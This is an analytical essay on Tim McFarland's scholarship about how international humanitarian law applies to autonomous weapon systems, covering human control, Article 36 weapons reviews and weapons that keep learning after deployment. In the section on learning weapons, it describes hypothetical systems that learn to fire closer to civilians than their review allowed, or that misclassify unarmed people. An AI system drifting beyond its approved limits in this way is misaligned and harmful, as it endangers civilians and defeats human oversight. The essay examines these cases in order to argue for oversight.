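# Tim McFarland on Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law

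## McFarland's question and his account of machine autonomy

Tim McFarland is an Australian legal scholar who studies how international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapon systems. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Some have been in service for decades, such as the Phalanx gun, which warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. Others are recent. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier, probably the first time autonomous drones had killed anyone.

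McFarland's main work is the book *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). According to Westphal's review, *Tim McFarland, Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, the book's primary conclusion is that IHL "presents no impenetrable barriers" to the continued development and use of such weapons. That conclusion rests on McFarland's account of machine autonomy, which owes a good deal to his first profession.

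McFarland took degrees in mechanical engineering and economics, held various information technology jobs and worked in the humanitarian law department of the Australian Red Cross. He then earned a law degree, followed by a doctorate at the University of Melbourne, which he finished in 2017. He turned his doctoral work into the book while at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, then moved to the University of Queensland. His staff page there, *Dr Tim McFarland*, lists him as a Research Fellow in the law school. The newest works on the page date from 2023, about a year before the deaths near Bakhmut, though Cambridge University Press scheduled a paperback of the book for May 2026.

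Defence money paid for part of this research. McFarland names the Australian Research Council and the US Air Force's research office in the book's acknowledgements. His Queensland summary paper, *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, discloses support from the Australian government's Next Generation Technologies Fund through Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre. Both works carry the usual disclaimer that the views are the author's own. The funding is not an argument against his reasoning, but readers who suspect that his answer suited the funders should know who they were.

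### The law he starts from

McFarland takes most of his law from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and protects victims of international armed conflicts. It bound 174 states when he wrote, but not the United States. He chose it partly because several of its articles restate customary law, the unwritten rules that bind every state, including those that are not parties to the treaty.

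The analysis relies mainly on three duties. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality rules out an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack are the duties in Article 57 to do what is feasible to verify targets, to limit civilian harm and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

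Much depends on what a person expects and can check. Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues, including McFarland, observe in a short 2020 guide to the law on AWS that a soldier with a bayonet has little difficulty with distinction or proportionality. The difficulty grows with distance and machinery, because the attacker has to rely on a device to bring about a lawful result. Liivoja and colleagues stress that the duty to take precautions falls on the user of an AWS and not on the AWS. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss AWS, have also affirmed that nobody can transfer accountability to machines.

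### What the book covers

McFarland asks "what, if any, special requirements and limitations the law imposes" on developing, acquiring and using AWS. He deals only with existing law and leaves aside the many proposals for new law. He uses the rules for international armed conflict because he thinks the differences from the rules for civil wars rarely matter for AWS. He considers autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, and autonomous navigation only as far as it contributes to that. He also assumes that the munition is otherwise lawful, since a chemical weapon is illegal whether a person or a machine aims it. Where lawyers disagree about what a provision means, he tries to use the most widely accepted reading rather than argue for his own.

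He also discusses autonomy in general rather than studying any one weapon, since nobody could say in 2020 what later weapons would look like. The argument has aged fairly well because it does not depend on any particular technology, but a commander could not use it to decide whether a given drone is good enough to use in a given street.

McFarland deliberately takes no position on whether states should build AWS at all, so the phrase "no impenetrable barriers" can mislead. He says he does not weigh ethical objections or worries about arms races, so someone could accept every step of the book's legal argument and still want a treaty banning AWS on those grounds.

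Like McFarland, Valentin Jeutner, a legal scholar at Lund and Oxford, starts from existing law in a forthcoming chapter whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Jeutner on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Jeutner also covers the law on when states may resort to force, whereas McFarland's book assumes that the resort to force was lawful. McFarland took up that question in a 2021 essay, *Autonomous Weapons and The Jus Ad Bellum*, where he argues that AWS make force a more attractive way to settle disputes, since a state need not risk its own soldiers. Rivals may treat even a defensive deployment as a threat and escalate, and they may misread a crisis because the troop movements that usually give warning of an attack could be missing. He urges caution but does not say that states should avoid such weapons.

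### Operator, controller, weapon

McFarland set out his account of autonomy in *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems*, an article published in 2016 in the 2015 volume of the *International Review of the Red Cross*. Much of the book's third chapter comes from this article. He names five factors: a system's autonomy varies with the task and the circumstances; autonomy concerns the relation between operator and machine; autonomous systems remain machines; autonomy will extend well beyond weapons; and autonomous systems will work together.

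McFarland uses "machine autonomy" to mean a system's ability to do its task with less interaction with a human operator than a manual system needs. In a manual weapon system, a person watches the target, judges what needs doing and works the controls. In an autonomous one, a controller, meaning hardware and software that operates the weapon in place of a human operator, does some or all of this. Its program repeatedly turns sensor readings into commands for devices such as the electric motor that pivots a gun turret. The operator still sets the task, but deals with the controller instead of directly with the weapon, and the designers decide how often the controller reports back.

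Under this definition, the word "autonomous" describes very little of what a weapon does. An autonomous weapon may hit the same target in the same way as a weapon with a crew. Autonomy is also different from endurance, since a remotely piloted aircraft can stay over an area for a very long time with a pilot in control throughout.

A system's autonomy also varies with the task and the circumstances. A drone might fly and search unaided but wait for a person's consent before it fires, and a system that normally runs by itself might refer an unexpected problem to its operator. This is McFarland's main reason for refusing to draw a legal line between "automated" and "autonomous" systems. Many writers do draw one, calling simple devices with preset responses "automatic" and devices with more elaborate rules "automated". They reserve "autonomous" for systems that go further, but disagree on whether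 the difference is the ability to adapt, complexity, or independence from the operator.

McFarland answers them most fully in "The Concept of Autonomy", his chapter in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), edited by Liivoja and Väljataga. He argues that the extent of human involvement and the complexity of the machine's behaviour are both plausible measures of autonomy, but that each captures only one aspect of it. A system can also have several levels of autonomy at once, with a person closely involved in one function and absent from another. A thermostat and the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines around 1788 have the same capacity for self-management as an advanced weapon, but much less of it.

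McFarland seems right that engineering offers no natural boundary, but lawmakers can still draw one. Law often draws lines on smooth scales, as with speed limits, and anyone who wants to ban or license some AWS will need a line somewhere. McFarland's argument implies that they can't find this line by studying the machines and will have to choose it for a reason. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) takes roughly this approach, offering a framework for definitions that depend on their purpose, which also suggests that the matter is still unsettled.

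The spread of autonomy beyond weapons matters because an attack starts well before anyone fires. McFarland's article cites American programmes for long-range surveillance imaging and for cargo aircraft that fly themselves. The cargo aircraft raise few questions under IHL. The surveillance system could raise serious ones even though it carries no weapon, because if its software labels a building as a command post and the staff rely on the label, the software has done part of the target verification. A definition that covers only the weapon would miss this. The book's focus on selecting and engaging targets gives such systems less attention, although McFarland allows for any function that contributes to those two.

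The article's examples of systems that work together include Hydra, a US project for an undersea vessel that would release smaller uncrewed craft. The swarm near Bakhmut had ten machines. Such systems can make it hard to trace the human decision behind a strike. If one machine finds a vehicle, another classifies it and a third attacks, an investigator may have to examine three programs, three sets of operators and the links between them.

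### The drone and the database

Most of McFarland's legal argument depends on his claim that autonomous systems remain machines. His example is a drone whose developers have programmed it to fire when a camera image matches an entry in a database with a probability above 95%. If the camera picks up a vehicle on a road and the software calculates a 97% probability of a match, the drone fires a missile. An onlooker would naturally say that the drone chose its target.

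McFarland answers that people made that choice earlier. They put the images in the database, which determined what kinds of thing the drone would attack, and they wrote the instruction to fire on a match. They also set the match threshold at 95%. If that figure is accurate, a match right at the threshold is wrong about one time in twenty, and a person accepted that error rate before the aircraft took off. In the 2021 chapter, McFarland cites the weapons lawyer William Boothby on what else people do before an autonomous aircraft attacks. They set the area and hours of the search, load the weapons, and put in the fuel that limits how long the flight can last. The computer then runs its program, and it cannot skip an instruction unless another instruction provides for that.

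McFarland writes of machines that "make decisions", but he keeps the phrase in quotation marks and explains in a note that it means only that the computer starts an action because of its program, not an operator's command. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes the strong autonomy that grounds responsibility and personhood from technical autonomy. McFarland means only technical autonomy, which a system can have in some degree without raising any issue of responsibility.

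ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls for a ban on AWS that target people. On McFarland's account, the title wrongly attributes the decision to the machine. But his example does not answer the worry behind the title. The people in the example chose a description, and the vehicle on the road happened to fit it. No one looked at that vehicle and judged that it should be destroyed. Those who object to AWS are usually concerned that no human made a decision about the particular target, and this remains true even though the drone has no will of its own.

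### What delegation does to a decision

McFarland acknowledges the difference. He argues that handing a task to a controller changes the human decisions behind an attack in three ways. The decisions become more general, because a developer or mission planner decides about all vehicles of a certain sort in a certain range of conditions, which is closer to making policy than a gunner's decision about one vehicle. They are also made earlier, perhaps hours before the attack by a planner or years before by a programmer. Finally, they rest on different information, since the planner relies on intelligence reports, test results and a forecast of the scene, while the gunner can see it.

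Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. Launching the weapon is a grave human decision. It covers everything in the area, is made before any target appears, and depends on what the crew believe about who is there.

Each change bears on the three duties. Proportionality requires a comparison of expected harm with expected advantage, and an expectation that someone formed in the morning may be worthless by the afternoon if a bus has broken down next to the target. The duty to call off an attack assumes that a person will learn of the bus in time, or else that the developers gave the controller some means of detecting it. (How much control people must keep for this, which diplomats discuss as "meaningful human control", is a further question.)

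In the 2015 article, McFarland concludes that control over these decisions, and responsibility for them, pass from the soldiers who traditionally made them to the people who develop and deploy the system. This does not settle whether a court could convict a developer. He also accepts that the rules of IHL may be limited in how far they can appropriately regulate the altered relation between soldiers and their weapons. This is more doubtful than the book's "no impenetrable barriers". The two statements are compatible, since a body of law can permit something and regulate it poorly, but readers who know only the book's main conclusion may miss the earlier doubt.

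### Systems that learn

The drone example suits McFarland's account because someone wrote the drone's rule, whereas in many current systems nobody writes the rule. Developers give the software many examples with the correct responses, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs fit. The program then uses those numbers to distinguish a lorry from a rocket launcher, and the developers may be unable to put the rule into words. If the machine fires at something none of them had in mind, it is harder to maintain that it is only carrying out their will.

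McFarland anticipates this objection. He replies that learning adds a layer between the developer and the machine's action, but the machine still runs its program. The 2021 chapter gives the example of radars that adjust themselves to keep the rate of false alarms constant as background noise changes. Nobody may know the exact setting at a given moment, yet the radar is doing what its designers meant it to do. He extends this reasoning to software that learns from data, including software that keeps learning in the field. Its developers wanted it to produce rules from experience, so he argues that the learning process represents the operator's intent. On this view, autonomy is "control applied in a different way, in advance rather than in real time".

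This holds up well as a claim about responsibility. People pick the training data, decide when the testing has gone on long enough and choose where to use the weapon, and they have still made those choices when a pattern emerges in training. It is much weaker as a claim about intent, because someone can intend a process without intending everything that comes out of it. The radar's designers understood the range of settings it could reach, but the developers of an image recogniser often have no comparable grasp of what it will count as a match. McFarland writes that adaptation leaves the software's purpose, as its designers defined it, unchanged. That is true of the purpose the designers had in mind, but they still have to find out whether the trained software serves it.

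*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a case in which a recognition system flags a person as armed, but a human checks the video and sees no weapon. The fault lay in the training data or in the patterns the system had learned, and users might not have been able to predict it. The human check prevents an attack, but nobody would check the video if the same recogniser were inside an AWS. The case is imaginary and doesn't show how common such errors are. But the reply fails in such a case, because the developers wanted software that recognises armed people and never chose, even in advance or in general terms, to attack an unarmed one. The 95% threshold might not help either, since in a trained system that figure comes from the same training and can be high when the answer is wrong.

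McFarland concedes much of this in a note to the 2015 article, where he calls training error-prone because real situations will always differ somehow from the examples. The concession does not seem to have changed how he writes about intent.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes from opaque learning systems and the deaths in Ukraine that law governing human decisions no longer accounts for what happens on the battlefield. The Bakhmut strike is poor support for this conclusion because, by Kokhanovskyy's account, the people who launched the swarm knew what it would do. The ordinary legal question therefore applies: did they have good reason to think that only combatants were in the field? A harder case is an unarmed person whom software classifies as a fighter, because the people in charge have made a decision without knowing everything it covers. Whether they were entitled to make that decision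 depends on how thoroughly they had tested the weapon and on the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons.

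## When an autonomous weapon is lawful and how it must be reviewed

In *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems*, McFarland proposes testing an objection to autonomous weapon systems by asking whether it would still have a legal basis if the system worked as well as a comparable one with a human operator. An objection that would still have one concerns autonomy itself, and better engineering will not remove it. Otherwise, the objection is technical and may lapse as machines improve.

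The most familiar objection is that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, quoted in Shany and Shereshevsky's *Programmed to Obey* (2025), doubted that they could because sensors may be inadequate, a robot cannot understand context, and programmers will struggle to turn the legal definitions of civilian and combatant into code. McFarland's test treats all three reasons alike, although the last two seem more fundamental than the first. If a machine identified combatants as reliably as a trained soldier does, the principle of distinction would give no reason to prefer the soldier. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) is harsher on such objections and warns against "phantom concerns" that rest on misunderstandings of technology and military operations.

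The objection is technical, but it still limits what a commander may do, because the law applies to the weapon the commander actually has. If that weapon cannot distinguish civilians from lawful targets, the commander may not use it where civilians are likely to be. Liivoja and colleagues imagine a ground system that attacks armed vehicles but cannot clearly identify people. Whether the same system can be used lawfully depends on where it is used. It is unproblematic in a zone that patrols keep free of civilians. In farmland where farmers carry guns against predators, the commander may need to adjust its settings. In a dense city with unrest and crime, its use becomes legally doubtful.

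Most experience so far comes from the easier cases in that range. According to the ICRC (2026), armed forces already use AWS against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. Decades of lawful service by the Phalanx gun are therefore little evidence of whether a machine could match a soldier in a town. The ICRC is worried because users are loosening the limits on where they use AWS and against what targets.

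### The weapons-law argument

Weapons law covers whether a weapon is lawful by its nature, while targeting law covers whether a particular attack is lawful. McFarland discusses weapons law in the book's fifth chapter, beginning with rules about specific types of weapon. In *Weapons Law* (2020), he reports that no law specifically addressed AWS. That was still so in June 2026, when the chair of the United Nations talks on AWS was circulating a draft text. However, states may add autonomy to a type of weapon that the law already regulates. Liivoja and colleagues note that the ban on anti-personnel landmines or the limits on booby-traps might apply to some AWS.

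Article 35 of Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate weapons, which are those that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. A further rule, on severe and lasting damage to the natural environment, has no special connection with autonomy. The ban on unnecessary suffering seems to depend mainly on the munition, since a bullet wounds in the same way whoever or whatever aimed it. The ban on indiscriminate weapons is harder to apply, and McFarland concludes that lawyers need an expanded understanding of "accuracy" to do so.

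Any useful measure of the accuracy of an autonomous weapon system (AWS) has to include errors in target selection. Accuracy usually means how close a shot lands to the point of aim. But an AWS usually looks for members of a category that its operator has set, as Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It can therefore hit exactly what it aimed at, such as a school bus, and still be wrong because the target is outside that category.

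Such a measure also depends on where the weapon is used. A hypothetical recogniser might flag 95% of military lorries and wrongly flag 1% of civilian ones. On a desert road where half the lorries are military, about 99% of those it flags will be lawful targets. Near a town where only one lorry in a hundred is military, the figure falls to about 49%, even though the recogniser's error rates are the same. A manufacturer could truthfully quote only the desert figure, but a lawyer would need the town figure too.

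Liivoja and colleagues argue that whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature depends on its normal intended use. Its lawfulness therefore does not depend on far-fetched settings where an indiscriminate weapon would do no harm, or on exceptional and unintended circumstances where a sound weapon might produce a bad result. Under this test, a state could field the recogniser for desert roads, but would have serious difficulty defending the weapon as lawful if it were designed for towns. Some AWS will fail the test, but it does not rule out all of them, which is enough to support McFarland's claim that the law does not bar AWS as a class.

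### Humanity and public conscience

Critics of autonomous weapons sometimes invoke the Martens Clause, which appears in many treaties on the law of war. Where no treaty rule applies, it leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers read it narrowly, as mainly confirming that custom still binds states when treaties are silent. Others think it allows humanity and public conscience to make a weapon unlawful by themselves. McFarland finds that, on either reading, the clause does not currently inhibit the development or use of autonomous weapons.

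Liivoja and colleagues, including McFarland, reason that the Martens Clause has had limited relevance to weapons since 1977, because the Additional Protocols codified the general rules on them that year. This is fair for the rules the Protocols cover, but Additional Protocol I repeats the clause in its first article, which would be odd if the drafters thought it no longer mattered much. Someone who thinks that no treaty rule deals with a machine's choice of a human target could argue that the clause was written for such a case. They would still have to show what public conscience demands, and governments have argued over AWS for years without much sign of agreement. The finding applies only "at present" and could change if opinion settled.

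Reviewers have described the book's position differently. Westphal stresses its neutrality. Moiz Khan, in a review for the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, also finds that it takes no side, but says it recommends a moratorium until suitable legal frameworks exist. That is hard to reconcile with McFarland's introduction or his main conclusion, so Khan's review alone is weak evidence that McFarland favours a moratorium. Khan's complaint that the book gives policymakers and practitioners too little practical guidance is fairer, because the book discusses AWS in general and leaves others to examine each weapon.

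### Who checks the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The reviewer can therefore clear the weapon, reject it or clear it with conditions. The treaty sets no procedure for the review, so a state may assign it to a standing committee or a single official.

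Compliance is poor. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, a small fraction of the number bound by the treaty. Those that do usually keep the results secret. The United States, which is not a party, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy but denies that customary law requires this. Buchan thinks that states outside the treaty still have a narrower duty to review weapons, because the Geneva Conventions require every state to "ensure respect" for IHL, and a state can hardly do that if it deploys weapons without checking them. This duty would apply only shortly before a weapon enters service and would cover only IHL, whereas Article 36 applies from the earliest study and covers all the international law that binds the state.

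This matters for McFarland's test because, if faults are technical and specific to individual weapons, someone has to check each weapon for them. The argument that the law can cope with AWS is much less reassuring if most governments never do these checks.

A traditional review also covers too little for an AWS. The reviewer of a rifle need not ask whether it can tell a soldier from a farmer, because the person holding it will do that. An AWS takes over part of this task. Writing in 2023 about weapons that learn, McFarland and Zena Assaad therefore agree with Boothby that the review must also cover targeting law. Reviewers must assess whether the technology, used in the way and circumstances the state intends, allows its users to comply with the rules on attacks.

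The reviewer then needs a minimum standard for the weapon to meet, and the law does not clearly set one even for people. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia referred to "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful. At least two states use "reasonable certainty" in their rules of engagement, and the San Remo handbook on such rules requires identification by sight or by certain technical means. Some specialists would require machines to perform at least as well as a trained operator, and better where possible. Others would set the required reliability according to how a failure would affect compliance with the rule in question.

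McFarland's test has the same gap, since "worked as well as" means little until someone sets the standard. Equal error rates may not be enough either, because many copies of one program can all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas soldiers' mistakes are mostly separate.

Buchan also asks how much of the equipment a review should cover. He treats Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts incoming rockets, as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a projectile to engaging it. He would also review software that only suggests targets to people, such as Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used in Gaza. In his view these are "means of warfare" because they contribute to the targeting process, even though people make the final decisions. He would exclude navigation software. This limit is sensible, and it brings in the unarmed systems that McFarland's book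 largely omits.

### Weapons that keep learning

Lawyers who review a weapon assume that the weapon used on the battlefield will be the one they examined. This is true if its software stops learning before it enters service, even if the software's workings are hard to understand, but it may not be true if the software keeps learning in the field.

McFarland and Assaad see three difficulties for the reviewer. The first is predicting what the weapon will do. Even fixed software is hard to assess in a complicated battle, and software that changes in response to events multiplies the possible sequences of action and reaction. The second is that the weapon has to keep meeting whatever standard of compliance the reviewer sets as it learns. The third is that a conventional review assumes the reviewer can get all the relevant facts about a weapon, and opaque software may not allow that.

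For a single review before deployment, the reviewer would need to study the learning algorithm, foresee everything the weapon might meet, including a clever enemy's tricks, and predict how each experience would change its behaviour. McFarland and Assaad doubt that this is feasible for any but the most tightly constrained systems. Many specialists therefore favour repeated reviews after deployment. These have a decent legal basis, because states that conduct reviews generally treat a weapon as "new" again if a modification changes its behaviour in a legally significant way. The same should apply when the weapon modifies itself.

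Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield, but a weapon that learns between reviews could fight in ways that nobody has reviewed. McFarland and Assaad therefore propose that each review cover both the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it might reasonably learn before the next review. If reviewers can be sufficiently certain of the limits of both, the series of reviews as a whole satisfies Article 36.

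They illustrate the kind of learning that matters with a system whose task is to "locate and shoot" targets. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first review approved a gun vehicle that fires at military lorries only when no civilian is within 200 metres of the target. Its shells throw dangerous fragments up to 100 metres, and in testing its misses landed no more than 40 metres from the lorry. Fragments could therefore reach at most 140 metres from the target, leaving a margin of 60 metres.

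In the field, the software learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving lorry. It hits more often, its worst misses now land only 25 metres away, and it still holds fire whenever a civilian is within 200 metres. McFarland and Assaad would call this optimisation, which needs no new review, because the weapon pursues the same goal more efficiently and the risk of unlawful harm has not risen.

Suppose the software learns that lorries are easier to hit near a market, where they slow down, so it begins to fire with civilians 80 metres away. It may hit nearly every time, but it now puts civilians in more danger, because fragments from even a perfect hit reach 100 metres. The weapon needs a new review so that someone can decide whether the state is still taking all feasible precautions in its choice of weapons and methods. McFarland and Assaad suggest constraining such a system so that it cannot learn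 to fire at shorter distances from civilians than those considered in the original review, even if firing closer would destroy more targets.

How often the weapon needs review depends on how fast its software learns. With the same figures, if the software could shorten its safety distance by at most 5 metres a day, after ten days it might fire with civilians 150 metres away, still beyond the 140 metres that fragments could reach. After twenty days the distance could be 100 metres, which is within that range. Reviews every ten days could therefore meet McFarland and Assaad's condition, but reviews every twenty days could not unless the designers locked the distance.

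Locking the 200-metre rule controls only the risk that someone thought to measure. The same vehicle might learn to fire after watching a lorry for two seconds instead of five. It would destroy more lorries before they drove off and never break the 200-metre rule, but it might also misidentify more of them. If it did, McFarland and Assaad's standard would require a review because the risk to civilians would have grown, yet a log of distances would not reveal the change. They quote Boothby's view that a weapon may learn to recognise civilians more reliably but not to loosen limits that reflect targeting law, and that testing should settle the cases in between, which would include the two-second rule.

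Repeated reviews would also be hard to carry out. Lawyers and engineers would need access to weapons in the middle of a war, and if each vehicle learns from its own experience, a force of 500 vehicles could soon contain 500 different weapons. Researchers are working on systems that would report their own changes and flag the need for a review, but McFarland and Assaad regard such automation as only part of a solution. Their condition may therefore permit much less learning in the field than the phrase "repeated reviews" suggests. I suspect many armed forces would find it easier to collect the data, retrain the software at home and review one new version.

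### Buchan on material change

Buchan rejects the view, held by Australia's defence department and several scholars, that AI weapons need continuous review. He thinks an existing weapon becomes new only when it undergoes a material change. Converting software that defends a state's own networks into software that pursues attackers onto theirs is a material change, but making a drone lighter so that it burns less fuel is not. A change in the law can also require a fresh review, so a new treaty on AWS would mean reviewing weapons that had already passed.

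This is close to McFarland and Assaad's distinction, and their question about legal risk is a reasonable way to decide which changes are material. The two approaches differ in timing. In Buchan's examples people make the change, so they know when to seek a legal review. A weapon that learns may change without anyone noticing, so a review that waits for a material change could come after the first unlawful attack. McFarland and Assaad's forward-looking condition is the better rule for such weapons.

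Buchan's account of testing causes more difficulty for McFarland's original test. He warns that if a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians very well in trials but nobody can explain why, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". Enemies can also interfere with the weapon, for instance by altering a school bus's appearance so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. Buchan says technical experts must satisfy reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they fail, the reviewer may restrict the weapon to defence or to stable surroundings, require direct human control, or reject it.

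None of this shows that a reliable AWS would be unlawful, so the objection remains technical in McFarland's sense. But the test assumes that the machine works as well as the alternative, and in practice someone has to establish that. The objection therefore stands until reviewers have enough evidence of the machine's performance, which could be well after the machine reaches the required standard.

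### When the machine obeys the law perfectly

Shany and Shereshevsky accept, for the sake of argument, McFarland's supposition that AWS may be more precise than weapons under human control and better at following the rules, but they still object. IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to. A soldier who sees an enemy conscript asleep under a tree may legally shoot, but may also decide not to. An AWS fires when it finds a match, so it tends to use force to the full extent the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that the freedom to hold back is fundamental to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in warfare. A weapon that removes this freedom could comply with all the rules and still conflict with their humanitarian purpose.

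One reply to Shany and Shereshevsky is that people can build in restraint beforehand. A commander can exclude sleeping soldiers from the target profile, if the sensors can recognise them, or limit the system to attacking vehicles. This would make an AWS more restrained than the law requires, and perhaps more restrained than some soldiers. It only partly answers the argument, because people often show mercy in response to something nobody listed in advance. But it does show that the argument is strongest against weapons that target people and fairly weak against those that intercept missiles.

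Unlike the complaint about distinction, their objection survives McFarland's test. It is less clear whether it is a *legal* objection. A commander breaks no rule of IHL by attacking every lawful target without pity, so it is hard to see how a machine could break one by doing the same. Shany and Shereshevsky claim only some support for a requirement of human control in the general principles of IHL. They find more in human rights law, which protects dignity and which they think could take priority over IHL on a humanitarian concern that IHL's drafters did not anticipate.

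McFarland's book covers only IHL, so it does not answer that part of the argument. An Article 36 review, however, must consider every rule of international law that binds the state. A reviewer in a country that has joined the main human rights treaties could therefore accept McFarland's whole analysis of IHL and still have to decide whether Shany and Shereshevsky are right.

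## How much human control the law requires

After a weapon passes its legal review, the people who use it still have to decide how closely to supervise it. McFarland separates two meanings of "control". The first, which he calls "human intervention", is operating a weapon directly by assessing a target, aiming and pulling the trigger. The second is everything else a state does to keep its use of force lawful, such as training soldiers, reviewing weapons, vetting targets in advance and issuing rules of engagement (the orders that tell troops when they may fire).

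The crew of a warship do very little after switching on an automatic anti-missile gun, but the navy has tested the gun, trained the crew and told them when they may switch it on. With an autonomous weapon system, people operate the weapon less directly, but those wider controls remain. Governments can therefore all promise to keep "control" and mean different things. McFarland notes in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence* that some states in the UN talks have tied control to direct human involvement, while others have stressed that a state spreads its control over force across many people and stages.

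### Where the demand came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in April 2013, in a paper on British policy by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews. Daniele Amoroso of Cagliari and Guglielmo Tamburrini of Naples give this date in *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*. The group later argued that international law requires such control over each attack, according to their *Filling the Empty Box*. By May 2014 the phrase was a major theme of the UN talks, according to Horowitz and Scharre (2015), and many supporters of a ban had taken it up.

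The vagueness of the phrase "meaningful human control" helped it spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) say its "constructive ambiguity" makes dialogue easier and lets diplomats avoid arguing over where automation ends and autonomy begins. McFarland thinks there is no such line in engineering, so he might have welcomed a standard that doesn't need one. But Amoroso and Tamburrini also call the phrase a placeholder that someone still has to define, and McFarland would define it very differently from the campaigners.

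### Control written in advance

McFarland set out his view in a July 2018 post on the ICRC's blog and returned to the subject in a 2021 chapter with Jai Galliott. The post's opening heading, *Autonomous control is human control*, states its thesis. He bases this on his familiar point that people determine a weapon's behaviour in advance when they write its software, "barring malfunctions". He concludes that people exercise control through the control system rather than losing control to it.

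McFarland defines meaningful human control as using whatever human or technical measures are needed to keep an operation within the commander's intent and all legal and ethical constraints. This may or may not require a person "in the loop", who approves each attack, or "on the loop", who watches and can step in. He objects to demanding live interaction for its own sake.

The thesis that autonomous control is human control proves less than it seems to, because it implies that every AWS that works as designed is under human control. The phrase "human control" can then no longer separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, and the distinction depends on what "meaningful" means. A reader of the post asked what was meaningful about control that works only in a limited range of situations, and only if all goes to plan. McFarland replied that the answer depends on the combined effect of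 live inputs, instructions in the software and any other controls. He did not say how much control is enough, and he granted that the definition did not seem settled.

The phrase "barring malfunctions" also excludes the cases that worry people most. When software fails, the control written into it fails too, leaving only what a person can do at that moment. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, ask how far human control can be programmed in. McFarland's answer is that armed forces may rely on autonomy only as far as they can show that it lets them stay within every constraint. This is more demanding than the heading suggests, because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use the weapon.

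McFarland is more persuasive when he separates control from other reasons for wanting a person involved. Some people want human involvement to protect human dignity, respect the public conscience, or keep wars from becoming too easy to start. These concerns would apply even to a weapon under perfect control. McFarland suggests that if states find these arguments convincing, they could recognise a minimum level of human involvement as a requirement in its own right, rather than presenting it as a question about control.

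### What Article 57 asks of people

In his 2022 article on minimum levels of intervention, McFarland examines what existing law requires. IHL contains very few rules on how people must control weapons of any kind, and it specifies no type or degree of human intervention. Any limit must come from its general rules.

Those rules place duties on people. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets and limit civilian harm, including through their choice of weapons and methods. The people who conduct the operation must take constant care to spare civilians, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

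McFarland reasons that people who owe these duties must keep the practical ability to perform them. In his view, they need at least enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and enough influence over the weapon to respond when circumstances change. How much is enough varies with the operation. For a gun that fires at incoming missiles over open sea, a radar picture and an off switch may be enough. But if a drone hunts vehicles over farmland for six hours, farmers will come and go long after the commander last looked at the area, so someone needs to keep watching, or the drone needs a reliable way to detect the farmers and hold its fire.

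The argument is sound, and it is hard to see how a lawyer could reject it without saying that the law imposes duties on people who cannot carry them out. But it does not settle how much ability the law requires. McFarland acknowledges that parts of the treaties suggest a very high standard, while states in practice accept considerable limits on human control. Soldiers cannot steer every missile in flight, and armed forces leave land and sea mines unattended for long periods.

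These precedents support McFarland's argument less than they appear to. A person usually picks a missile's target before launch, so the missile resembles an AWS in only one respect. The mine is a closer match, since it stays inactive until something triggers it. But most states eventually decided that the general law was too permissive about anti-personnel mines and banned them by treaty. The history of mines therefore supports McFarland's account of what existing law tolerated, but it also supports his opponents' view that existing law was inadequate.

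The duty to cancel an attack is hard to apply when nobody is watching, because nothing can "become apparent". A commander might also argue that cancelling was not feasible without a radio link, but accepting that argument would reward ignorance. The better reading is that the commander must consider the missing link earlier, when choosing the weapon, because Article 57 also covers the choice of means. If a supervised weapon was available and would have done the job with less danger to civilians, the commander should have used it. This reading fits McFarland's principle and makes his minimum stricter than a test of what the operator could do after launch.

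### Managing the risk of failure

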